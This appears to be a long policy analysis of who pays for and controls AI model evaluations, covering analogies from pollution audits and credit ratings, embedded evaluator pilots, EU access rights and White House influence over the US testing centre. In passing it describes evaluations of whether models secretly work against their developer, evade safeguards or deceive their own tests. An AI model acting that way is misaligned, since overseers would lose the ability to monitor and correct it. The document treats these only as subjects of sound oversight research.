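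The researchers later had some readings repeated at the other plants, so they could compare auditors' reports under each system with actual pollution. Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. They reported only 7% of plants as above the limit for particulates (small particles in smoke), but 59% were above it in the repeat readings. Auditors tended to report figures just under the limit, because such a figure was less likely to attract attention than a very low one.

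The new system made false reports of compliance about 80% less likely. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the plants in the new one, so the improvement can't have come just from more honest firms joining the trial. But some false reporting continued. Auditors in the new system reported 39% of particulate readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat readings.

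The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because of less water pollution. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the economists' research network, gives the fall as 28%. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Those plants faced the greatest risk from an honest report, because the regulator usually reserved closure notices and power cuts for extreme violations.

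The trial doesn't isolate the effect of changing the payer, because it also assigned auditors at random, paid them nearly twice the usual fee, repeated some of their readings and later added a bonus for accuracy. Duflo and colleagues say that they can't separate these effects, and that some of the changes probably wouldn't work alone. An auditor whose readings were never repeated could keep the higher fee or share it with the plant. Even with repeat readings, a reputation for leniency would still win business unless auditors were assigned at random.

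Two comparisons provide some evidence about the separate parts. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began. Auditors still working under the old system, in which plants hired and paid them, also became more accurate after a surprise repeat visit. The researchers didn't randomise either comparison, so both are weaker evidence than the main result, but they suggest that checking an evaluator's work helps even when the developer pays.

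An AI institute shouldn't expect an 80% improvement. Gujarat's auditors sold cheap reports in a market where almost everyone knew the reports were unreliable, whereas the best-known AI evaluators depend on being believed. A false report is also easier to catch in Gujarat, because a second team can repeat the reading at the same pipe with the same equipment. Two honest AI evaluators can get different scores from the same model, so an evaluator accused of leniency can blame a difference in method.

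Random assignment would also be hard to copy. In the trial's first year, 42 audit firms were working in the two regions, far more than the three or four bidders for some British contracts. An institute can still stop the developer from choosing its own evaluator, but it can't pick one at random from a large pool.

Gujarat extended random assignment to the whole state in 2015, using software that prevents the auditors and the regulator from choosing who audits which plant. The plants now pay a fixed cost for their audits, whereas the trial used money raised for the study. The statewide scheme is therefore closer to a pooled fund than to public purchase. J-PAL gives no results for it. Such results would help show whether industry can safely fund audits as long as it doesn't choose the auditor.

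### Factory inspections and company accounts

Later research on clothing, toy and electronics factories comes closer to isolating the effect of who pays. International brands have auditors inspect their suppliers for child labour, excessive hours, blocked fire exits and similar violations. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill analysed 16,795 of these audits, which one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. Some were paid for by the brand and others by the factory or its agent.

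Auditors recorded 8% fewer violations when the factory's side paid, recording 5.9 instead of an average of 6.5. The analysis compared audits of the same factory, so the difference isn't simply due to better factories paying for their own audits. It also controlled for the auditors' training and experience and whether the visit was a surprise. But nobody assigned the payer at random or repeated the inspections to find out how many violations there really were.

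The 8% effect is far smaller than the one in Gujarat, although the two studies measured different things. One likely reason is that the brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a factory had little opportunity to shop for a lenient auditor even when it paid. If so, letting a developer pay for its evaluation does less harm when someone else controls the rest of the arrangement.

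Other features of the audit team mattered about as much as who paid. Teams recorded 4% fewer violations when they included someone who had audited the factory before. Each extra training course taken by the team's best-trained member was associated with about 0.14 more recorded violations, so five more courses would roughly offset the effect of the factory paying. An institute with a limited budget might learn more from a well-trained evaluator who has a developer as a client than from a novice who has no clients.

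South Korean regulators sometimes appoint a company's financial auditor instead of letting the company choose, which provides evidence on whether it matters who chooses the examiner. Bae, Choi and Kallapur (2021), in *Does Regulator Selection of Auditors Improve Audit Quality?*, compared the same companies in periods with and without an appointed auditor. They found no improvement in the hours auditors worked, in how often they qualified their opinions, or in two signs that managers were manipulating reported profits. They therefore question whether letting clients hire and fire auditors threatens independence.

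Other Korean studies had different results. An earlier one, *Does auditor designation by the regulatory authority improve audit quality?*, found that companies with appointed auditors had lower "discretionary accruals", the parts of reported profit that depend on managers' judgement and can be used to make results look better. Since 2019 some companies have been allowed to choose their own auditor for six years, after which the regulator appoints one for three. Kim and Kim found that this system was associated with better financial reporting.

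The companies argue that the prospect of a new auditor was enough to produce the improvement, whoever chose the auditor. Asia Business Daily's *Accounting Association Also Raises Need to Ease Designated Audit* reports that discretionary accruals at the affected companies fell from 0.016 in 2018 to zero in 2019, the year before the appointed auditors arrived. The companies dislike the system, so they have a reason to argue this, but the timing supports them. AI institutes could use the same effect by telling an evaluator that a different team will test the next version of the model and see the evaluator's records.

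### Bond ratings

Credit rating agencies resemble AI evaluators in that a few of them do most of the work. The agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Moody's began charging issuers, the organisations that sell bonds, in 1970, while its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) kept charging investors until July 1974.

In *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) used the four-year gap to study how the payer affects a rating. They compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While investors paid S&P, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After S&P started charging issuers, its ratings rose to the same level as Moody's.

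S&P's ratings rose by an average of about a fifth of a category, according to Jiang and colleagues. That was enough to reduce the interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points, a saving of $51,000 a year in 1974, or more than $222,000 in 2010 money. S&P raised its ratings only on bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, either because they were likely to bring in higher fees or because their issuers had weaker credit and needed the help more. A general change in S&P's methods would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

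The comparison doesn't show which ratings were right, since S&P may have been too harsh when investors paid. *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* (Mählmann, 2011) provides a better test of accuracy. Companies that had been with a rating agency for longer had higher ratings than similar companies but didn't default less often. Investors seem to have noticed, because they paid less for these companies' bonds than the ratings would suggest.

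Ratings can still be biased when their readers pay for them. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes research in which participants' ratings leaned towards the position of the investor who was their client. Presumably, an investor who owns a bond wants it rated highly, and one betting against it wants a low rating. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could examine the rating for themselves. These findings are preliminary, but they suggest that an institute or donor hoping for a particular answer could bias the evaluations it pays for.

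The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, defends charging issuers for ratings, arguing that this gives markets a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives, including government-sponsored ratings. It finds that even among the mortgage securities at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis, those with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years.

This shows that the agencies ranked the securities in roughly the right order, though they could still have rated all of them too highly. An AI evaluator might similarly be right that one model is more dangerous than another while understating the danger of both. A developer choosing between two safeguards could still use that result, but it could badly mislead a regulator whose rules apply above a fixed threshold. A bias as small as the one at S&P would be enough to put a borderline model on the wrong side of that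 threshold.

In 2010 the US Senate voted for a plan by Senator Al Franken to have a board, rather than the issuer, choose which agency would rate new structured securities, such as bundles of mortgages. The final Dodd-Frank Act only required the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea, and the commission reported in 2012 but never put it into practice. Critics had argued that agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to compete on quality, and that investors might take an assigned rating as officially approved. Both objections would apply to a body that assigns AI evaluators, although it could address the first by giving more work to evaluators whose results others can reproduce.

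### How far reputation helps

In the model, an evaluator with a good reputation loses more if it is exposed. In a companion study, Duflo and colleagues found some sign of this even in Gujarat, where auditors known for accuracy could charge more. They also think that auditors have a stronger reason to protect their reputations in a market with few of them. There are few specialised AI evaluators, and METR's harsh reviews of Anthropic's reports fit the theory.

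But reputation has failed before in markets with few firms. Duflo and colleagues cite recent American history as evidence that even a very concentrated market doesn't keep reports reliable without regulatory oversight. Each client is also more valuable to a firm that has few of them. A rating agency with thousands of issuers can risk offending one, while an AI evaluator may have only two or three developers to sell to.

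Reputation also depends on readers who can recognise bad work. Bond investors eventually learn who defaulted, but if an evaluator says a model couldn't help someone build a weapon, years may pass without an event that proves the evaluator right or wrong. An institute with expert staff can partly make up for this by recognising bad work itself, even in evaluations it didn't pay for, much as sophisticated investors seem to restrain the agencies that rate the companies they invest in.

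### Evidence from AI evaluations

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of AI evaluation findings by who paid for them. Kalkar and colleagues argue for a pooled fund by analogy with credit ratings and other industries. Adan and colleagues examined how free evaluators were, but not whether the freer ones reached different conclusions.

The closest large dataset is in *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), which covers 101,843 results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score, so there was nothing to compare it with. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

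The data behind these differences distinguish developers from outsiders but don't record who paid the outsiders. The differences also may not come from developers flattering their own models, since two teams with no conflict of interest could easily get different scores if one allowed the model longer answers. Reuel and colleagues found that reports left out at least one basic setting, such as the wording of the prompt or the maximum length of an answer, in 96.5% of cases. Developers' own reports were worse than outsiders' in this respect.

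Other AI research addresses related questions. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) compares which harms developers and outsiders cover. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), a review of research on AI coding tools, recommends giving less weight to studies funded by the companies that sell them, and relies on independently funded work where it can. This is a sensible precaution, but the review doesn't measure how much the funding changed the results. It also calls the studies funded by GitHub, which sells one of the tools, methodologically rigorous.

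*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) explains that evaluators' independence is hard to study because researchers would need to know what would have happened under a different arrangement. Dave and colleagues built a simulation of developers, an evaluator, funders, regulators and customers, with language models making some of the decisions. So far they have used it to study the effects of keeping test questions secret. It could presumably model payment too, but they treat it as a source of hypotheses and don't claim that it can predict what real organisations will do.

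There may also be too few AI evaluations for an ordinary comparison. Suppose paying for an evaluation had the same effect in AI as in the factories, reducing the number of problems found from 6.5 to 5.9. Researchers would need about 270 evaluations of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, even if the counts varied only by luck. In the study of system cards described earlier, outsiders had done only about 166 evaluations. Those evaluations also covered different models and risks, so the number needed would be higher. Failing to find an effect in today's data would therefore be weak evidence that there isn't one.

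An experiment like the one with forensic psychologists would be more practical. An institute could give 100 qualified graders the same answers from a model, tell half of them that the developer had hired them and half that a government had, and explain the deception afterwards. It would soon know whether the client's name alone changes the marks. To measure the effect of wanting repeat business, it would also have to let some graders believe that the client would decide whether to hire them again.

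## The objection that evaluators depend on developers whoever pays

An institute can pay an evaluator's whole fee and still be unable to give it access to the model. If the developer refuses access, or only grants it a few days before release, the evaluator learns little, whoever is paying. Some critics conclude that all evaluators of closed models depend on developers, including those that work for governments.

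Gabriel Alfour has argued this at length. According to the podcast Clearer Thinking, he co-founded the AI safety start-up Conjecture and advises the AI policy non-profit ControlAI. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026) complained that AI policy groups cared too much about respectability when most politicians had never heard of the risk of human extinction from AI. He turned to evaluators in a later essay, using METR, Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute as his main examples.

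### Alfour's case

Alfour's main complaint is that developers decide whether evaluators get access, when they get it and what they must keep secret. He quotes METR's chief executive, who told an interviewer that METR had worked under non-disclosure agreements and had no formal permission to warn anyone about worrying findings. He also reports that unnamed insiders fear losing access if they criticise a developer publicly.

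People also move between developers and evaluators. METR's chief executive used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI, and the British institute's chief technology officer once led OpenAI's governance team. Alfour thinks shared friends and career prospects would make evaluators lenient even if no developer threatened them. He doesn't think public money solves this problem. In his view, taxpayers and donors are paying for tests that help developers, who give up almost nothing in return.

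He also argues that evaluations matter only where the law requires someone to act on them. Apollo Research assumed in its published plan that regulations would require outside audits and action after a worrying result. Alfour replies that no such regulations exist, and that as far as he knows, no outside evaluation has ever blocked, delayed or restricted a model. Evaluators also attract money and talent that could have gone into campaigning for those regulations.

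Alfour's last argument is that developers should have to prove their research is safe before they continue, because leading experts disagree about whether advanced AI will kill everyone. He argues that evaluators instead let developers carry on until somebody shows that a particular model is dangerous. The public then has to find the evidence, using tests that can't establish safety. The British institute says it doesn't aim to designate any system as "safe".

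Alfour has a stake in this argument too, since he recommends that people who fund evaluators consider ControlAI instead.

### What his readers replied

Several readers disagreed in the comments. One listed laws that already regulate AI, including the EU's AI Act, New York's RAISE Act, California's SB 53 and South Korea's framework act. Another pointed out that the EU's code of practice calls for outside evaluations of systemic risks. So Alfour was wrong that no relevant regulation exists, but a law can require an evaluation without requiring anyone to act on the result. The Illinois audits, for example, will check whether a developer has followed a safety framework it wrote itself.

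His claim that evaluations have never restricted a model also leaves out smaller effects. Brundage and colleagues report that developers changed their models to fix safety problems found in voluntary British and American tests, though this falls well short of blocking a release.

Other readers thought evaluators were making regulation easier to pass. Legislators can more easily require a test that somebody already knows how to run, and the law then only has to make a voluntary practice compulsory. One reader compared this with American drug regulation, which developed over decades before the government began requiring manufacturers, in 1962, to prove that their drugs worked. It is hard to know whether evaluators have sped up legislation or given politicians an excuse to wait. The Illinois law and both federal bills rely on outside evaluators, which slightly favours these readers' view.

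One reader replied to the point about staff that expertise is scarce, and that financial regulators also recruit from the firms they regulate. The reader wanted Alfour to criticise what evaluators had done, not whom they had worked or lived with. Alfour answered that outsiders have to use such connections as evidence because companies and evaluators keep so much else private. The connections make leniency more likely, but they don't prove that it happened. METR's reviews of Anthropic are better evidence because they show how an evaluator behaved, and METR kept its access after publishing sharp criticism.

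One reader who partly agreed with Alfour raised a different problem. If an evaluator truthfully reports that today's model can't cause a catastrophe, people may become complacent about the next one. A public buyer would have the same problem, and could reduce it only by stating clearly which model version the finding covers.

### Whether access matters more than payment

In the previous section's calculation, an evaluator gained nothing by softening its report once a third body assigned the work. But this assumed that the developer had to give the evaluator access.

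If the developer can turn away an evaluator it dislikes, the evaluator again expects to gain £800,000 by softening its report, even if the institute would pay for all the future work. The institute faces a similar temptation, since it could lose access to the next model if the report is harsh.

METR's statements support Alfour here. A METR representative wrote that developers' willingness to share access and information was a bigger bottleneck than METR's capacity or expertise. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight.

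Developers can also make a test much less useful without refusing it. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports that developers have limited what evaluators could learn about a model and demanded "razor-thin" turnaround times. These reports are second-hand, so it is hard to tell how common the problem is. The British institute planned several weeks for its most thorough tests. Even an honest evaluator with only five days could run a bank of questions but not a study with human volunteers.

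A test can also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. By then the developer's own staff may have been using the model for months. Apollo argues that such tests couldn't have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. They also reveal little about the developer's monitoring and controls, on which many of the risks depend. Apollo would gain work from the deeper access it recommends, but an institute that buys a test of only the final version will still face the gaps Apollo describes.

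Alfour's argument is much weaker for models that anyone can access. When two governments tested GLM-5.2, they didn't need the developer's consent because the model's weights are open. A consumer group can likewise test a released chatbot with an ordinary account. In these cases, the payer may well have more influence than the developer.

Who pays still matters for closed models, even though the developer controls access. Access limits what an evaluator can find, while payment can affect how it interprets and reports its findings. An evaluator with complete access could still write a misleading report to please its client. A public buyer that pays in place of the developer solves the payment problem but still has to solve the access problem.

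### American access by agreement

The American government has had to renegotiate its access as presidents and policies changed. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to share the results of safety tests with the government, but President Trump rescinded it soon after taking office. The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* reports that the American centre's May 2026 agreements with three developers are renegotiated versions of ones made under Biden. The immediate cause of the change in policy was Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding software vulnerabilities that the company had declined to release it publicly.

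In June, Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary framework for testing models before release. A developer can give the government access to a new model for 30 days before the public gets it, so that officials can look for cybersecurity threats and prepare for them. The National Security Agency runs a classified process for measuring the models' abilities.

In *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* (deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues), experts at the Atlantic Council, a think tank, mostly welcomed the order but doubted parts of it. Tess deBlanc-Knowles thought a developer might rush its model to market instead of waiting. She also expected confusion about which agency companies should deal with, because the American centre had previously led this kind of testing. Raul Brens Jr. questioned whether 30 days was long enough, given that the government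 had taken about two months to coordinate its response to Mythos.

Thirty days is enough for automated tests and some expert red teaming. The most demanding tests would take up the whole period, since Stein and colleagues allow a month for each, and would leave the developer no time to fix any problems found. An institute would also need its suppliers under contract before the 30 days began. Deloitte's British chemistry and biology contract took five times as long just to go from the bid deadline to signature.

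Classified tests also limit a public buyer to suppliers with the right clearance. Steven Tiell, another of the Atlantic Council's experts, points out that state governments and companies that run essential services may have to act on findings they can't check.

American officials can't use the executive order to make access compulsory. One section bars agencies from requiring code audits, licences or permits before a model's release. Congress could still make access compulsory by law, because an executive order binds only the executive branch. Until Congress does, the American centre can negotiate for more time or deeper access but can't insist on either.

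### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. These embedded evaluators could follow a model through training and look at how staff use it before release. This would address many of the complaints about late and shallow testing, but the developer would still decide whom to invite and on what terms.

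Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, which now belongs to the consultancy Accenture. Faculty had earlier mapped AI models' safeguards for the British institute. Anthropic is paying for the evaluation, and acknowledged in its announcement that this isn't how it should work, according to an earlier report linked in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic therefore controls both the payment and the access.

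Anthropic announced in October that it was also working with SecureBio and talking to several other organisations, including Hugging Face. It said it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or reveal commercial secrets. Instead, it gives evaluators deep access and has them share their evidence and conclusions. Readers who can't see the evidence then have to trust the evaluator, so it matters a great deal who decides what the evaluator may publish.

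Dario Amodei of Anthropic said evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the negotiations who said both companies had sought significant control over publication because they feared the findings would reveal trade secrets. According to Stan's summary of the Reuters story, the companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

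Anthropic said this account didn't fit all its work with evaluators. It said evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish. It keeps a right to review and approve reports from new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI denied wanting to approve whole reports. It said it usually removes secret details and lets evaluators say when it has made large cuts.

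Anthropic's distinction makes some sense, since new evaluators are more likely to misunderstand a model or reveal a secret by accident. But the distinction also gives them a reason to be agreeable until the company trusts them. If an institute wanted to bring new evaluators into the field, they would start on the weakest terms.

The companies also worried that embedded staff might take secrets to a rival. One proposal would have employees watch the evaluators at work, and another would bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. A public buyer might want a similar ban to prevent conflicts of interest. But a ban imposed by developers leaves the evaluator with fewer places to go if its host becomes difficult, so it could make the evaluator more dependent on that host.

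OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company presents them as a pilot with the following parts:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developer and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful actions.
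- Transluce will assess how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception.
- Goodfire will study models' internal workings during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make improvements.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. Both periods are long compared with earlier outside tests, but employees usually keep their access for longer than six weeks.

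*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's account of its publication terms with OpenAI. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it cannot ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the system's records. If it found no such record and OpenAI refused to confirm the story, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how that limited its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings, but it means the public may never learn what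 employees say most candidly.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Mowshowitz agrees but welcomes the pilot because OpenAI chose to run it and the evaluators are credible. He is less sure about Goodfire, whose work looks to him like an ordinary contract. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down.

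The pilot partly answers Alfour's complaint about the burden of proof. Apollo will test four specific claims, including that training didn't encourage models to work against their developer. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes this design more generally, with developers making safety claims and evaluators trying to verify or disprove them. The developer then has to say what it believes and provide evidence. But OpenAI can still release a model if a claim fails, and Apollo warns that embedded evaluations may not achieve much if companies give the findings little weight.

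### The European right of access

Articles 91 and 92 of the EU's AI Act set out how the European Commission can use the powers it gained in August 2026 over general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks.

Under Article 91, the Commission can ask a developer for the technical documents the Act requires it to keep and any further information needed to check its compliance. The AI Office can begin with an informal "structured dialogue". A formal request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect or misleading answers.

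Article 92 allows the AI Office to test the model itself if the information obtained under Article 91 wasn't enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Office must first consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states.

The Commission can demand access to a model through its API or other technical means, including source code. Its power to appoint independent experts comes close to Leicht's proposal, because a public body would choose the evaluator and the developer would have to give it access. The AI Office's €9 million tender is partly based on the same article, according to the Future of Life Institute.

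A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum would be €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million, or 15% of turnover, for one with a turnover of €100 million. Fines this large would make an outright refusal expensive for almost any developer, unlike the $1 million that Illinois can charge for a first violation.

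The Act also allows action after a bad result, which Alfour thought was missing. Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission decides whether to use this power, so a worrying test result doesn't automatically lead to a ban.

The main limitation of the Commission's right to test is that it is clearest after a model's release, because the Act generally exempts research and development before a model goes on the market. It would be of little use against the dangers Apollo describes during training and internal use. The European right doesn't depend on goodwill, but it may start only on the day of release, whereas a voluntary American agreement can give officials access a month earlier.

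The appointed experts must also be independent of AI developers, which may rule out some of the best-qualified people. SecureBio, for example, now works with Anthropic as an evaluator. The Act requires the Commission to adopt detailed rules on how evaluations work and how it selects experts. Those rules will affect how many evaluators are eligible and how independent they are.

A right of access is also of little use to officials who don't know what to ask for. Kai Zenner, a European Parliament adviser who helped draft the Act, warned in 2025 that regulators needed "real experts" but were losing them to technology companies that paid better. The Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months, so there is still little evidence on whether developers will cooperate promptly or contest each request.

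### What the right is worth to a buyer

The table compares what an institute can obtain with and without a legal right like the EU's.

| What the buyer needs | With voluntary access | With a right like the EU's |
|---|---|---|
| Access before release | Possible if the developer agrees | Uncertain, because the right is clearest after release |
| Its own choice of evaluator | Depends on what the developer will accept | The public body appoints the experts |
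| Enough time | Depends on negotiation and the launch date | The public body can keep testing after the launch |
| Access after a harsh report | The developer can refuse next time | The developer risks a fine if it refuses |
| Publication | Depends on the agreement | Still limited by protection of trade secrets |

The most valuable difference is in the fourth row. If a developer can't shut out an evaluator that criticised it, the £800,000 incentive in the earlier calculation largely disappears. The developer could still offer the evaluator other work, so the buyer would also need contract terms on conflicts of interest.

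An institute without a right of access to developers' models can still ask for agreements that cover several models, guarantee a minimum number of days for testing and let the institute name the evaluators. It can also publish how long it had with each model, what it asked to see and what the developer refused. These steps don't force a developer to cooperate, but they make a refusal more embarrassing. A government that buys a lot of AI could also make access a condition of its contracts with developers.

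When access is uncertain, an institute should be careful about what it buys. A bank of biology questions will work on any model, including those with open weights, so it stays useful if one developer withdraws. A contract for a six-week examination of a single closed model could be worth nothing if the developer changes its mind. Before signing one, the institute should get the developer's written agreement to the dates, the evaluators and the depth of access.

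## Whether a government buyer is itself independent

A legal right of access and a careful contract protect a test from the developer's influence, but not from that of the government that ordered it. Leicht's argument depends on the public buyer having less of a stake in the result than developers and campaigners do. Governments have several interests that favour different results.

| Government's interest | Result it would find convenient |
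|---|---|
| Attracting AI investment | Models made at home are safe |
| Using a model itself | The model is safe enough to buy, and its weaknesses stay secret |
| Rivalry with another state | The rival's models are weak or dangerous |
| Avoiding embarrassment | Nothing shows that officials missed a danger |
| A dispute with a developer | That developer's models are dangerous |

In 2026 the American government had several of these interests in one company at once. Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk (Mitchell, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026). Yet Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) reported that in April the administration was seeking wider access to the company's Mythos model. In June the administration issued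 a directive that led Anthropic to disable another model, Fable 5. According to PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, officials acted because they feared users could bypass the model's safeguards.

The American centre seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but its results had little influence, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. If the centre had reported that the safeguards were weak, Anthropic's supporters could have attributed the finding to the Pentagon's quarrel with the company. If it had reported that they were strong, sceptics could have pointed to the officials who wanted to use Anthropic's models. Neither group would have needed evidence that the testers were dishonest, the same problem Leicht saw with donors.

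### What happened at the American centre

In April 2026, Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, started as director on a Monday and was out by Thursday. The Commerce Department announced that it had selected Chris Fall, a science official from Trump's first term. A department official told Mitchell that the department had decided to move in a different direction. Unnamed people quoted by the Washington Post said the White House had pushed Burns out because officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic, according to Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026).

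At about the same time, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to co-manage the centre: Michael Kratsios, who runs science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director. This account emerged only in October, when Reuters repeated a report by the news site The Information, which cited a senior Commerce official.

The centre's agreements with developers also changed with the administration's policy. It had renegotiated its older deals with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect Lutnick's directives and the president's AI action plan, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Transformer reports that later in May the department removed, without explanation, a section of its website about the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

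In June the centre stopped publishing its assessments. Unnamed sources told the Wall Street Journal that officials, including Cairncross, had told the centre to pause them while the government implemented Trump's executive order on testing. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the Journal's story, mentions growing concern that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the instruction, saying that numerous agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

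Congress's first questions came before August, the date the Associated Press gives, and they came from the president's own party. On 26 June the Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to Kratsios and Cairncross asking them to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". Budd (2026), in *CAISI Letter*, pointed out that the centre's public reports had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

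Fall resigned in July. The Commerce Department confirmed this on the record, and one of its officials told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment was always meant to be temporary. The department expected to name a successor within weeks, but the centre still had no permanent director in November.

On 13 August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with China, wrote to Lutnick asking why the White House had ousted both directors (Khanna, 2026). In the same letter, however, he wrote that Fall had resigned. He also asked why the centre had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Trump's AI action plan had directed the centre to study this and publish evaluations "as appropriate".

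In October Reuters relayed The Information's report of the plan to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. An unnamed White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect people still working there, and the White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre, according to ABC News.

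Less than two weeks later, Cairncross reportedly lost his own job. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *White House fires cyber director in wake of outages, sources say* that the Pentagon's chief information officer would replace him.

The directors' departures, the vacancy and the letters from Congress are on the record. The claims about the reason for Burns's removal, the instruction to stop publishing, the planned move and the informal reporting all come from unnamed sources. Those sources spoke to four news organisations and their accounts are consistent, so the general picture of growing White House control is probably right, though the motives are much less certain.

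### Altered findings and missing ones

None of this reporting describes an official altering a finding. Khanna's complaint about Chinese propaganda comes closest to describing a withheld finding, but it doesn't establish whether the centre ran those tests and withheld the results or stopped running them. It would also be odd for this administration to hide such a finding, since it would embarrass China.

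However, a government can mislead the public without altering any results, by choosing which ones to publish. Suppose an institute tests 20 models honestly and gets 12 reassuring results and eight alarming ones. If it publishes accurate reports of all the reassuring results but only two of the alarming ones, 86% of the published results will be reassuring, compared with 60% of all the results.

The centre still published after the June instruction, releasing *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) in July, about a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to the AI Security Institute, the main finding was that Kimi K3 trails the leading American models. One report can't establish a pattern, and there was good reason to warn people quickly because Kimi K3 was about to become freely downloadable. But if the centre keeps publishing about Chinese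 models and not about American ones, readers abroad will have good reason to discount its reports.

Security is a real reason for some of the silence, since a report that explains how to get a hacking tool out of Mythos would help attackers. Even Budd, who supports publication, praises the expertise of the National Security Agency, which runs the classified tests. Security is a weaker reason for hiding the rules of the testing programme. The White House finished its voluntary testing framework in August and still hadn't released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

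Officials briefed only invited companies on the framework. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported fears that other companies wouldn't volunteer for tests they knew too little about. In November the cyber director's office refused to hand over key documents about the framework, despite the government's September agreement with a non-profit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the government treats all developers alike.

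### The case for being close to the president

ABC News reports that some people think the move towards the White House could help the centre by bringing it more prominence and perhaps more money. The centre lacked influence where it was. Transformer describes how presidential advisers and business leaders competed over what to do about Mythos and Fable, while the government's own technical experts played a small part. Nobody in the government or at the companies has to listen to the centre, so an independent finding may change nothing.

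The British institute is close to power but continues to publish openly, which suggests that the two are compatible. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. According to Transformer, the institute feeds its work into regulation and works with the National Cyber Security Centre.

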